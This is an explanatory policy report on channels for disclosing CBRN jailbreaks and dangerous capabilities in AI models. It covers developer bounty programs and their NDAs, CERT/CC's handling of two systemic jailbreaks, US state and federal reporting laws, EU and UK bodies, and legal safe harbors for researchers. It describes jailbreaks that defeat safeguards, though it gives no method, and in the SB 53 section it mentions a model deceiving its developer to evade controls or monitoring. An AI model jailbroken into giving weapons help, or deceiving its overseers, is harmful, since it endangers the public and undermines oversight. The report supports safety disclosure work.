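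FLARE-AI's published design includes special legal guidance only for child sexual abuse material, although possessing or sending some CBRN information may also be an offense. The difference may partly reflect whom Longpre and colleagues consulted. Their list includes Thorn, a child-safety organization, but no organization devoted to chemical or biological weapons.

The child-safety experts suggested a procedure that would suit weapons findings fairly well. The finder would give the evidence to the authorities and file a separate report that identified the model and the type of risk but contained no sensitive material. Someone could quickly write similar instructions for CBRN findings, but deciding where to send the evidence would be harder. FLARE-AI directs people who find child abuse images to NCMEC, the national clearinghouse in the United States. The routing rules that Longpre and colleagues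 describe send security vulnerabilities to CERT/CC and realized harms to incident databases, but they name no destination for weapons knowledge and don't mention health agencies or DNA suppliers.

Under FLARE-AI's design, databases would get only the public part of a report, while developers would get the full technical details. That works for a jailbreak, but for a dangerous capability in an open-weight model it might send the most hazardous details to several companies, none of which could withdraw the model. A careful student could still use FLARE-AI to write a short report without the details, send it to one recipient and offer to discuss the rest, but would have to know to take these precautions.

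### What the large developers accept

Company programs for such findings are recent. In August 2024, Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* reported that no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot output. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. The table gives OpenAI's terms as the company published them in March and July 2026, and the other companies' terms as Barton-Cooper and Gleave described them.

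| Company and program | CBRN jailbreaks | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Bio Bounty Program | Accepted for biology, if universal | Application, NDA; $50,000 reward |
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | Out of scope | Public program; covers misbehaving agents and some other abuse risks |
| Anthropic, CBRN bounty | Accepted | Admission, NDA; no disclosure without consent |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreak program for Fable 5 | Out of scope | Open to anyone; no NDA and no payment |
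| Google DeepMind | Excluded from vulnerability program | Feedback buttons inside the product |
| Meta | Excluded from vulnerability program | None described |
| SpaceXAI | Excluded from bounty | Email address for model problems |

The April version of OpenAI's biology program offered $25,000 to the first person who found a single prompt that made GPT-5.5 answer five biosafety questions from a new chat without triggering moderation. In July OpenAI (2026) made the program ongoing and private, doubled the reward and began taking applications continuously. After July 27 only GPT-5.6 was in scope. OpenAI promised to tell the program's researchers about later changes, so people outside the program may not know which newer models it covers.

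This program rewards people for defeating safeguards on a fixed set of questions, so it is not a channel for reporting dangerous capabilities. Someone who noticed, without a jailbreak, that a model was unexpectedly good at one step of making a pathogen could not submit that finding. OpenAI's public program isn't an obvious alternative. It considers problems outside its listed categories case by case, if they create a direct path to harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps" (OpenAI, 2026), but a capability in a model that people have already downloaded has no such remedy.

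Anthropic has also run its CBRN testing in rounds. In 2025, *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* invited experienced red-teamers to apply for a round that ended on May 18. A researcher who finds something between rounds, or whose application the company rejects, needs another way to report it.

### The price of admission

The NDAs are broad. The one described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Anthropic's terms, quoted by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, forbid participants to disclose even fixed jailbreaks without the company's express consent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that such terms could stop a participant from reporting a weakness to a government, or to another company whose model shares it. Katie Moussouris, who set up Microsoft's first bug bounty, wonders why anyone would sign an NDA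 to tell an organization what is wrong with it.

Companies have a reason for some secrecy. A universal jailbreak that produces weapons advice is dangerous while it works, and even after a repair it may give someone the idea for a variant. This could justify keeping the prompt secret for a long time. It is a much weaker reason to forbid the finder from saying, a year later, that the safeguards failed and the company repaired them.

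Anthropic gives researchers more freedom to publish other kinds of flaws. It says it fully supports their right to publish ordinary security bugs and asks only to coordinate the timing. The Fable 5 program has similar terms, and participants may report the same jailbreak to other affected companies. Anthropic launched the program with a draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks, meant to help companies and governments discuss them consistently. A company that can run an open program for cyber jailbreaks could probably run one for CBRN, though it would need reviewers with very different expertise, and submissions might contain information that is hazardous even to store.

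Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that people outside the bounty programs have no safe way to disclose a CBRN jailbreak to a developer. This is slightly too strong if it means that no address exists. Anthropic published an email address in 2024 for any concern about the safety of its models, and SpaceXAI has one too, though Barton-Cooper received only an automatic reply from it. But finders who have only an address don't know who will read their message, when to expect an answer, or whether the company will hold the testing against them. The last point matters because probing for harmful output usually breaks a developer's usage policy, and the promises of legal protection in security programs may not cover jailbreaks.

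### Google's reason for excluding jailbreaks

Google has publicly defended excluding jailbreaks, saying that disclosure programs are the wrong tool because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a company block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both may be right, since a company can block a known class quickly and still have a model that is generally easy to jailbreak. Even so, a slow fix seems to be a reason to extend the embargo rather than decline the report.

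Barton-Cooper and Gleave also tried what Google offers instead. A user can give a response a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but gets no acknowledgment and can't track the report. Google also has a form for reporting illegal content, which carries a warning that the company may take no action. Neither has room to describe the method, so a finder could report one alarming answer but not the technique that produced it.

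The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which several leading developers exchange safety information, treats capabilities as a separate kind of finding. It lists "capabilities of concern" alongside vulnerabilities and threats, and gives CBRN as an example. But the arrangement is for member companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so an outsider would have to persuade a member to pass a finding on.

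### Developers and hosts of open-weight models

The surveys provide the least information about the models for which outside finders matter most. None of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues compared belongs to a Chinese developer or a hosting platform. They consulted experts from Meta, NVIDIA, Cohere and Hugging Face, among others, but none from a Chinese developer, and they acknowledge that most of the organizations were North American or European. Piao and colleagues sorted vendors by product type, so their figures don't show whether companies that release model weights are more or less receptive than others.

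The known policies of individual companies aren't encouraging. Meta, which has released the weights of many of its models, excludes jailbreaks and harmful content from its disclosure program. OpenAI's biology bounty lists GPT-5.6 but not gpt-oss-120b, the company's open-weight model.

Economic incentives explain this neglect. A company pays for bug reports because it can fix a product it still controls, which protects its customers and its reputation. A report on a model whose weights are public may embarrass the developer and can improve only its next release, so probably few companies would pay $50,000 for one. Developers of open-weight models are therefore unlikely to build good channels just because closed developers have.

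Hugging Face may turn out to be more useful than the developers. Avijit Ghosh, one of FLARE-AI's lead designers, works there, and the company was one of the system's collaborators. If Hugging Face accepts reports through FLARE-AI, a finder could notify the host and the developer together. But Longpre and colleagues don't explain how Hugging Face would judge such a report or what it would do next.

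### Whether anyone acts on a report

A company's written policy is a poor guide to how it handles reports. A company may exclude jailbreaks but quietly fix the ones it hears about, or run an elaborate program but leave reports unread. In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*, Longpre says that finders either email a flaw to the developer, "never to be seen again", or post it on social media. Piao and colleagues cite an earlier case in which researchers reported the same weakness in several commercial language systems, received few responses, and found that most of the providers had not fixed it. Nobody has counted how common these experiences are.

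The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) published one of the few public records of a jailbreak report's progress. In early 2025, David Kuzsmar and Jacob Liddle each reported a jailbreak that worked on the products of many companies. CERT/CC's notice, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), lists when it told each vendor. It told Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on March 6, Meta on March 18 and X on April 8. CERT/CC published the notice on April 25, seven weeks after telling the first five companies and 17 days after telling X.

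Of the seven, only DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases the weights of its main models, has a statement on record. It answered within three weeks, classed the finding as a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in the system's architecture, and promised to keep improving the model's protections. CERT/CC recorded that it had received no statement from the other six, but it also wrote in the same notice that various vendors had provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreak. Perhaps some of the six replied informally, or made changes without telling CERT/CC which ones. Readers can't tell from the notice which products were still vulnerable when the details became public.

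The case shows that CERT/CC will accept a jailbreak report that many companies' programs exclude, and that it can get an answer from a Chinese developer. It is a less reassuring model for handling weapons findings. CERT/CC rated the jailbreaks as low in severity on their own, and its public notice explained how both worked. It would surely handle a pathogen finding differently, but its reporting form has no separate procedure for one.

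FLARE-AI has no record of results yet. The security researchers who tried it were testing whether they could complete the form, and Longpre and colleagues leave its effect on reporting rates and response speed to future research. Researchers could gather such evidence for both FLARE-AI and the companies by sending every channel the same real but fairly harmless flaw and recording who answered, how long they took and whether the flaw disappeared. This would take some of the reviewers' time and would not show how a company treats a report about a weapon.

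## Government channels: what the laws and orders cover

Some of the most useful responses to a report about an open-weight model require government agencies to act. Whether the doctoral student can prompt those responses depends on who may report through each channel, whether the office accepts reports about a capability that has not yet harmed anyone, whether the report can be anonymous, and what officials must do with it.

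### The 2023 order's company reports

The Biden administration's order of October 2023 came closest to a federal system for reporting capabilities. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense, and it directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company that was developing a dual-use foundation model or intended to. The companies had to provide information on:

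1. how they were training the model and protecting that work against sophisticated attackers;
2. who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected them;
3. how the model performed in red-team tests, and what the company had done in response.

Until the government issued guidance on testing, the third item had to include any tests of whether the model made biological weapons easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use, even if nobody had been harmed. The order's interim threshold was 10^26 computing operations in training, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

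Outsiders had no role in this system. The order required a company to report its own tests, but not to forward outsiders' findings. The student's finding would probably have reached the Commerce Department only if the developer had repeated the experiment. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finalized the rule when President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

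### Executive Order 14409 and Gold Eagle

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It sets up a voluntary arrangement and does not bring back the company reports. Developers may ask the government whether a model they are building counts as a "covered frontier model", and may give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. The order does not mention biological or chemical weapons. It allows agencies to share their assessments with researchers "as appropriate", but it provides no way for researchers to send findings to the agencies.

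The order also directed the Treasury to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with other agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The government launched it as Gold Eagle on July 14, according to a summary by the law firm Steptoe, *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*. The White House (2026) said in its announcement that Gold Eagle had already begun to take in and rank weaknesses, but gave no numbers.

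Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, reported that anyone, including independent researchers, could submit a weakness through VINCE, the platform that the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) operates. Jamison (2026) explained in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* that in August CISA added software that checks incoming reports and removes duplicates, and that reports meeting the requirements for coordinated disclosure then become cases in VINCE. Researchers can use a pseudonym, as with other reports to CERT/CC.

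Gold Eagle, however, deals with software weaknesses found with AI's help. Suppose the student's altered model discovered a serious flaw in a widely used web server. Gold Eagle would want to know about the flaw so that the server's maintainers could repair it. It might be more worrying that anyone could download a model able to find such flaws, but the order does not direct the clearinghouse to collect that kind of information. A pathogen finding would fit its purpose even less, because the order directs the clearinghouse to validate software weaknesses, set priorities for fixing them and distribute patches.

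The student could still try VINCE, since CERT/CC accepted reports of jailbreaks in 2025, but nothing guarantees that the report would reach anyone who understands biology. By its terms, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a finder could not use it to demand an answer.

*AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, advised participating companies to check whether the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 would shield them from liability, and warned that the act was due to expire on September 30, 2026. The act protects the sharing of cyber threat information, so even if it were permanent, it would probably offer little protection for a report about a pathogen.

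### California's critical safety incidents

California's SB 53 gives outsiders a route by statute. It requires the governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to set up a mechanism through which either a developer or "a member of the public" can report a critical safety incident. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, defines such an incident as any of the following:

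1. a death or injury that follows when someone without authorization accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights;
2. harm that follows from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
3. a death or injury that happens because people have lost control of a frontier model;
4. a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

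The student's finding fits none of these categories. The first three require harm that has already occurred. The fourth doesn't, but it covers only models that deceive their developers, and a model that openly answers a question about a pathogen isn't doing that.

The student's finding might show a catastrophic risk, which the act defines to include expert-level help with a biological weapon, but it would not be an incident under the second category. That category covers harm that results from such a risk, so even a person with excellent evidence that a model could help cause a mass killing would have no incident to report until somebody used it. This holds even if the model's weights have been released, which the act treats as deployment because to "deploy" a model includes making it available for others to modify or copy.

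This fits poorly with the legislature's stated purpose. Legislators wrote in the act's opening findings that timely incident reports would help the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. An official who wanted to accept the student's report could cite that sentence, but would have to interpret the definition very loosely.

The act also excludes many models because they were trained with too little computation. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b appears to have used less than a tenth of that. OpenAI reported about 2.1 million hours of training on Nvidia H100 chips, which even at full speed, roughly 10^15 operations per second, comes to about 7.6 × 10^24 operations. The legislators wrote that models behind the frontier might one day pose significant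 catastrophic risk and that this could require another law. The act encourages developers to voluntarily report incidents involving smaller models, but it does not invite the public to do so.

One exclusion is easier for a finder to deal with. The definition of catastrophic risk leaves out information that is already publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. The student would have to search papers and textbooks but, unlike under Tse and colleagues' standard, wouldn't have to show that rival models lack the same ability.

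### What California asks for and what it does

Under the statute, the reporting mechanism must include four items:

1. the date of the incident;
2. the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
3. a short and plain statement describing it;
4. whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model, meaning the developer's own use.

These items suit an event better than a capability, which has no obvious date. Outsiders will often be unable to answer the fourth item. The list does not include the model's version, the testing method or any evidence, which officials would need in order to check a claim. However, a short statement is much safer to send and store than a set of transcripts.

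The portal is open and linked from *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a page on Cal OES's website. According to the page, members of the public and developers can "confidentially submit" reports of critical safety incidents. The page also covers the summaries that large developers must file about risks from their internal use of models, but it lists no category for other warnings.

Cal OES does not mention anonymous reports on that page. The four statutory items don't include the reporter's name, so the office could accept a report without one, but the list is a minimum and it may ask for more. The promise of confidentiality goes further than the statute's protections for outsiders. The act requires strict limits on who may see reports about internal use, but for other incident reports its main protection is an exemption from the California Public Records Act, which lets anyone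 request state documents.

That exemption applies to "a report of a critical safety incident". It is unclear whether it would cover a finding from the student that did not meet the definition. California might be able to refuse a request for the document on other grounds, such as security, but a finder worried about an information hazard would want to know about this uncertainty before submitting a report.

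Cal OES also treats reports from developers and outsiders differently. It "shall review" reports from developers and "may review" reports from the public. It does not have to acknowledge an outsider's report, check it, or tell the developer or a DNA supplier. It may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, state agencies or the federal government, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. An outsider's report could therefore reach a federal health official only if Cal OES chose to review it and forward it.

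Developers must report an incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Nobody outside Cal OES can yet judge how well the channel works. Starting January 1, 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Because it does not have to review reports from the public, a low figure could mean that the public sent few reports or that officials reviewed few of them. The annual reports would be more informative if they also included the number of submissions received and rejected, but the act does not require this.

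Two other provisions of SB 53 may help a finder more. Whenever a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that includes "a mechanism that enables a natural person to communicate" with the company. The developer doesn't have to answer, but an outsider should at least be able to find a way to contact it. The act also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that received a credible report and then assured the public that its model posed no such risk might violate this rule, although the act excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. The act's protections for certain employees who report risks don't cover independent researchers.

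### New York's version

New York will open a similar channel on January 1, 2027, when its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), another Wiley Rein alert. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition of a critical safety incident, size threshold and four report items as California's law. Members of the public may report, but officials have to review only developers' reports. The student's finding would fail to qualify for the same reasons as in California.

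The differences are mostly in the office that carries out the law. New York is creating a dedicated one inside its Department of Financial Services, and large developers will pay its costs. The office will be able to make rules and to share incident reports with other government bodies at its discretion. The act lists "potential ongoing risks" as one thing to consider when sharing them. The office's annual reports, which begin in 2028, may include any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, as well as recommended changes to the law. If someone at the office read a capability report that did not qualify as an incident, the report could still influence those recommendations.

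The act does not apply to accredited colleges and universities in New York to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models, probably to spare them the duties of a developer. A doctoral student at Columbia would presumably still count as a member of the public, but the wording is broad enough that a cautious university lawyer might want the new office to confirm this.

New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The period begins when the company determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts that give it reason to believe one has. An outsider could supply those facts, so a message to the company might start the period for a report that the state must review. This could be more effective than reporting to the state directly, but only if the finding meets the definition of an incident.

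### Federal offices that know about weapons

The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could judge the student's claim better than either state. It is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, and it tests models for biological, chemical and cyber risks, among other work. It has published evaluations of models from DeepSeek, so it has experience with open weights from a foreign developer.

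The Commerce Department set up CAISI as a contact point for industry. It works with companies through voluntary agreements and does not appear to have a dedicated form or procedure for outsiders to report dangerous capabilities. A researcher can write to CAISI, but without a procedure has no way to know whether ordinary email is safe for the details, who will read the message, or whether CAISI will tell the agencies that deal with DNA suppliers and disease outbreaks.

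The FBI takes tips from anyone, online or by telephone, and doesn't require a name. Its field offices have weapons of mass destruction coordinators, and under federal guidance, DNA suppliers should contact one if an order looks suspicious. A coordinator is probably the most promising federal contact for an American student with a biological finding, because the job already involves talking to laboratories and suppliers.

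The FBI mainly investigates people. Its tip form is for suspected crimes and threats, but when a model can do something dangerous, there is no suspect except perhaps the person who got the model to do it. An agent may not know how to test the claim, and the student may hesitate to send a police agency evidence of an experiment with weapons information. An anonymous tip would reduce that worry but would also make it hard for the agent to ask technical questions, and without the answers the FBI may not pursue the report.

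### Britain and the European Union

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body similar to CAISI. It has specialists in chemical and biological misuse and tests leading models, usually by agreement with their developers. It has no statutory duty to receive or answer reports from the public, and it seems to have no dedicated public channel for outside researchers to report dangerous capabilities. A researcher could raise a concern informally, but this again depends on having contacts at the institute.

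In November 2025, the European Commission opened a dedicated whistleblower channel to its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. People can write in any official EU language and attach documents. They can stay anonymous and still receive updates and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox, which solves the FBI's problem with anonymous tips. Of the channels discussed here, this one is the best designed for people who are afraid to report.

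The European Commission's tool for reporting breaches of the AI Act suits independent researchers less well than insiders. The Commission presents it mainly as a channel for people with a professional connection to a model's provider, so someone who has only downloaded the weights may not qualify. The report must also concern a suspected breach of the Act, and a dangerous capability is not in itself a breach.

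A finder might get around the second obstacle because the act requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Its preamble gives lower barriers to weapons development as an example, so the student could argue that the provider failed to test for the capability or tested badly. This argument does not depend on anyone having been injured, and it can apply to a Chinese or American company that offers its model in Europe. Releasing the weights does not exempt a provider from these duties. The act presumes that the duties apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, but even this is probably too high to cover gpt-oss-120b.

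The AI Act has another route that does not depend on a breach. A scientific panel of independent experts advises the AI Office and can issue a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The student's concern fits that description quite well. The public can't issue an alert, so the student would have to persuade the panel to take up the matter. The AI Office could then decide whether to use its powers, which include telling a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though a recall would not remove existing copies.

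The table compares these channels for someone in the student's position.

| Channel | Who may report | Capability without harm | Anonymous reports | What the recipient must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 US order (ended January 2025) | Developers only | Yes | No | Collect company reports |
| Gold Eagle, through VINCE | Anyone | No; software weaknesses | Pseudonym accepted | Sort and validate; no duty a finder can enforce |
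| California, SB 53 | Developers and the public | No, except some deception by models | Not stated | Review developers' reports; may review the public's |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developers and the public | No, except some deception by models | Not stated | Same as California |
| CAISI | No dedicated route for outsiders | Within its expertise | Not stated | Nothing specified |
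| FBI | Anyone | Unclear; the focus is on crimes and threats | Yes | No specific duty for AI findings |
| UK AI Security Institute | No dedicated route for outsiders | Within its expertise | Not stated | Nothing specified |
| EU AI Office | Mainly people connected to a provider | Only as evidence of a breach | Yes, with a secure inbox | Follow up on suspected breaches; may use its powers |

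## Contract, hacking and whistleblower law: what protects a finder

Testing a model for dangerous capabilities may break a contract or, less often, a law. The risk depends largely on whose computer the model runs on. Someone who tests a commercial chatbot has usually agreed to terms that forbid asking for dangerous content, and the company can close their account. A doctoral student who runs downloaded weights on a university machine has no such account. Most of the protections on offer are for people who test chatbots.

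### The 2024 safe-harbor proposal

Two years before FLARE-AI, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to punish good-faith research on their models (*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, 2024). More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the idea.

The 23 co-authors knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during public-interest research. They withheld most details to protect the researchers. In the case they did describe, an artist showed that Midjourney's image generator had a plagiarism problem. The company repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation. Suspensions without refunds could cost a researcher hundreds of dollars, and opening a new account was difficult because the company also blocked credit cards and email addresses.

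Longpre and co-authors drew their evidence of chilled research from informal conversations among themselves and their colleagues. Some researchers waited for others to go first and then kept to the same limits. Some chose tamer attacks than they would have liked, and some shared sensitive findings only with close contacts, so defenders might never hear of them. Longpre and co-authors acknowledge that their sample leaves out anyone who was too worried about liability to do the research. The conversations are good evidence that the fear exists, but not of how much research it has prevented.

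The proposal has two parts. Under the legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to threaten or sue researchers who follow its disclosure policy. Specifically, it would:

1. make no claim under copyright's ban on bypassing technical locks;
2. treat the research as authorized under the federal computer-crime statute;
3. waive any terms of use that would forbid the research;
4. make it known that the researcher acted in good faith if somebody else sued.

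The technical safe harbor covers account access, because a company that never sues can still end a project by locking the researcher out. The company would make reasonable efforts not to penalize good-faith research, offer an appeal, and restore accounts it had suspended by mistake.

In return, researchers would test only the systems the policy covers, avoid harming users or disrupting services, and promptly report what they find. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for as long as publishing them would be illegal. Ninety days is a reasonable time to fix a chatbot but makes less sense for an open-weight model.

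In 2024, Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" in their security programs to decide what counts as good faith. Longpre and colleagues thought the most important condition of a legal safe harbor was that the company should not be the only judge of this. OpenAI responded to an early draft of their paper by extending its own safe harbor to academic research on model safety, though the scope remained somewhat ambiguous.

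Longpre and colleagues argue that bad actors could not gain protection just by claiming to be researchers, because it would depend on their conduct, which a court or company could examine afterwards. Somebody who extracted weapons advice and told no one would have broken the disclosure rules and could not claim protection. The protection also would not legalize acts that were already illegal.

This reply works well for lawsuits, since a developer loses little by waiting to see how a person behaved before suing. It works less well for account bans, because a malicious user may get the answer while the company is still finding out who they are, and a later review can't undo that. Longpre and colleagues partly address this by suggesting that universities and other trusted bodies could vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse of their access. But a hobbyist would then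 need an institution's approval, even though the proposal was meant to make research depend less on connections.

A company can waive only its own claims. Longpre and colleagues say their proposed legal safe harbor would not cover criminal liability, and they recommend that governments provide separate protection.

### Computer-crime law

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization or to exceed authorized access. It also lets some victims sue, usually if they have lost at least $5,000. A finder who breaks a chatbot's usage policy might wonder whether that exceeds authorized access.

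Breaking a chatbot's terms of use probably doesn't violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled on a police officer who had searched a license-plate database in exchange for money. It held that a person exceeds authorized access only by entering a part of a computer that is off limits to them. The officer was entitled to use the database, so he hadn't violated the CFAA, even though his purpose was improper. By this reasoning, a paying user who types a forbidden question into a chatbot has only breached a contract, because they are entitled to use the chatbot.

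Jailbreaks are harder to classify. They get past a barrier, but that barrier restricts what the model will write, not access to a file or database. Longpre and colleagues say only that the legal analysis of attacks on AI models is complex. An accusation of hacking can be useful to a company even if it is legally weak. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking and asked the court to dismiss the case.

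In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) for good-faith security research. The department's definition covers testing, investigating or correcting "a security flaw or vulnerability". The researcher must try to avoid harm and must use the results mainly to promote security or safety.

It is unclear whether dangerous content counts as a security flaw. If a chatbot explains how to grow a pathogen, nobody has broken into a system or stolen data, and the software may be working as designed. A prosecutor could reasonably conclude that the person who elicited the explanation was not doing security research. Someone who reports a jailbreak has a better argument that they were, because a jailbreak defeats a control that the developer installed. Someone who only measures a model's knowledge of pathogens has the weakest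 argument, although their finding may be more important.

Longpre and colleagues noticed this gap and widened the definition to include any behavior that a company's usage policy forbids, but their wording has no effect on prosecutors. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, a policy memo (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, June 2024), pointed out that Congress had encouraged companies to protect security research but not yet AI safety research.

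The 2022 policy is also weaker than a statute. The department can withdraw it, and it doesn't bind state prosecutors or a company that wants to sue. Even so, federal prosecutors seem unlikely to charge a careful finder for prompting alone. The uncertainty probably does more harm through university lawyers, who may tell a student to stop because they can't rule out the risk.

### Copyright's ban on breaking locks

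Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Because software is a copyrighted work, researchers feared that a court might treat jailbreaking a model as bypassing such a measure. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the recommendation of the head of the Copyright Office.

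In the rulemaking round that ended in October 2024, researchers asked the U.S. Copyright Office for an exemption for "trustworthiness" research on AI systems, which includes testing them for bias and other harmful behavior. The office refused, as IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported. Its standard required evidence that the conditions for an exemption were more likely than not to be met (U.S. Copyright Office, 2024).

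According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, an official named Wilson explained that the office had looked at each harm in the petition and concluded that an exemption would not cure it, so the refusal was not a judgment on the research itself. This makes sense, because a company that bans a researcher's account is controlling access to its own service, and an exemption from copyright law would not reopen the account.

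Although the researchers failed to get an exemption, the Copyright Office's reasoning gave them an official reason to think that they might not need one. The Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, had repeatedly asked the office to confirm that the researchers' techniques did not violate Section 1201. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomed the final rule because it gave that confirmation. A court could still disagree, particularly about a technique that the office had not considered.

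The U.S. Copyright Office has begun its next round of Section 1201 exemption requests, but it isn't clear whether AI research is part of it. On October 28, 2026, the office sorted the new requests into ten classes, but its overview, *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, names only one of these, on repairing computer programs. Supporters must submit their evidence by December 7, 2026, and opponents by February 22, 2027. Any new exemption would start in October 2027, so even a successful petition would not help someone testing a model now. The office also intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for medical device repair, so the current exemption for good-faith security research should continue.

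### HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research

HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounty programs for other companies, announced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on January 20, 2026. Organizations can use this framework to authorize testing of their AI systems and give researchers legal protection. It has much the same aim as the legal half of the 2024 proposal. Ilona Cohen, the company's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that it built on the Justice Department's policy and HackerOne's existing safe harbor for security research. Unlike either of those, it is also meant for people who study AI safety and unintended outputs.

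Under HackerOne's older *Safe Harbor*, research done for extortion doesn't qualify, and researchers should try to clarify borderline cases before they begin. If the two sides disagree about good faith, they should look to common practice in security research. This is fairer to the researcher than letting the company decide, but it works only if a common practice exists. Longpre and colleagues found that AI researchers had very different ideas about when to notify a company and whether to release their prompts, so a company and a finder could each cite a respectable precedent.

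The framework protects a finder only if the organization that controls the system has adopted it. It is unclear how many leading developers have done so. Most of the leading developers that Barton-Cooper and Gleave compared still excluded jailbreaks from their vulnerability programs in August 2026. A finder should check the company's terms before relying on the framework.

A company's promise to a finder cannot bind prosecutors or third parties, such as a cloud provider whose servers the finder used. It could still help a finder charged under the CFAA, because a prosecutor would struggle to show that access was unauthorized if the owner had permitted it in writing. That permission would be no defense to a charge under another law, such as one on weapons information.

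### Whistleblower law

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people from the organizations that pay them. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) uses his case to argue for stronger protection of insiders. An unaffiliated finder has no job or equity at the company to lose, so gains little from these laws.

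Even insiders have limited protection. The United States has no single federal whistleblower law. Sayidali and colleagues explain that private-sector workers are generally protected only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, and that most states protect only reports of legal violations. A worker who reports a dangerous model may therefore be unprotected, because the model may not violate any law.

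California's SB 53 protects some employees who warn of a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no law. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Even a contract red-teamer would probably not be covered.

The federal proposal, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, is broader. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, and it would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. Contractors were in the bill as introduced, although Sayidali and colleagues credit a later version with adding them. The bill would protect people who report a violation of federal law, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. A worker who suffered retaliation could get the job back, double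 back pay and compensation, and no contract could waive these rights.

David Relman, whom an AI company hired to test its chatbot, would probably count as a contractor under the bill. It would have protected him if he had gone to a regulator, a law enforcement agency or Congress, but it doesn't list newspapers. The bill does not settle whether a bounty hunter's reward counts as pay for work. If it does, bounty hunters might also be covered, which could limit a company's power to use an NDA against one who reported to the government.

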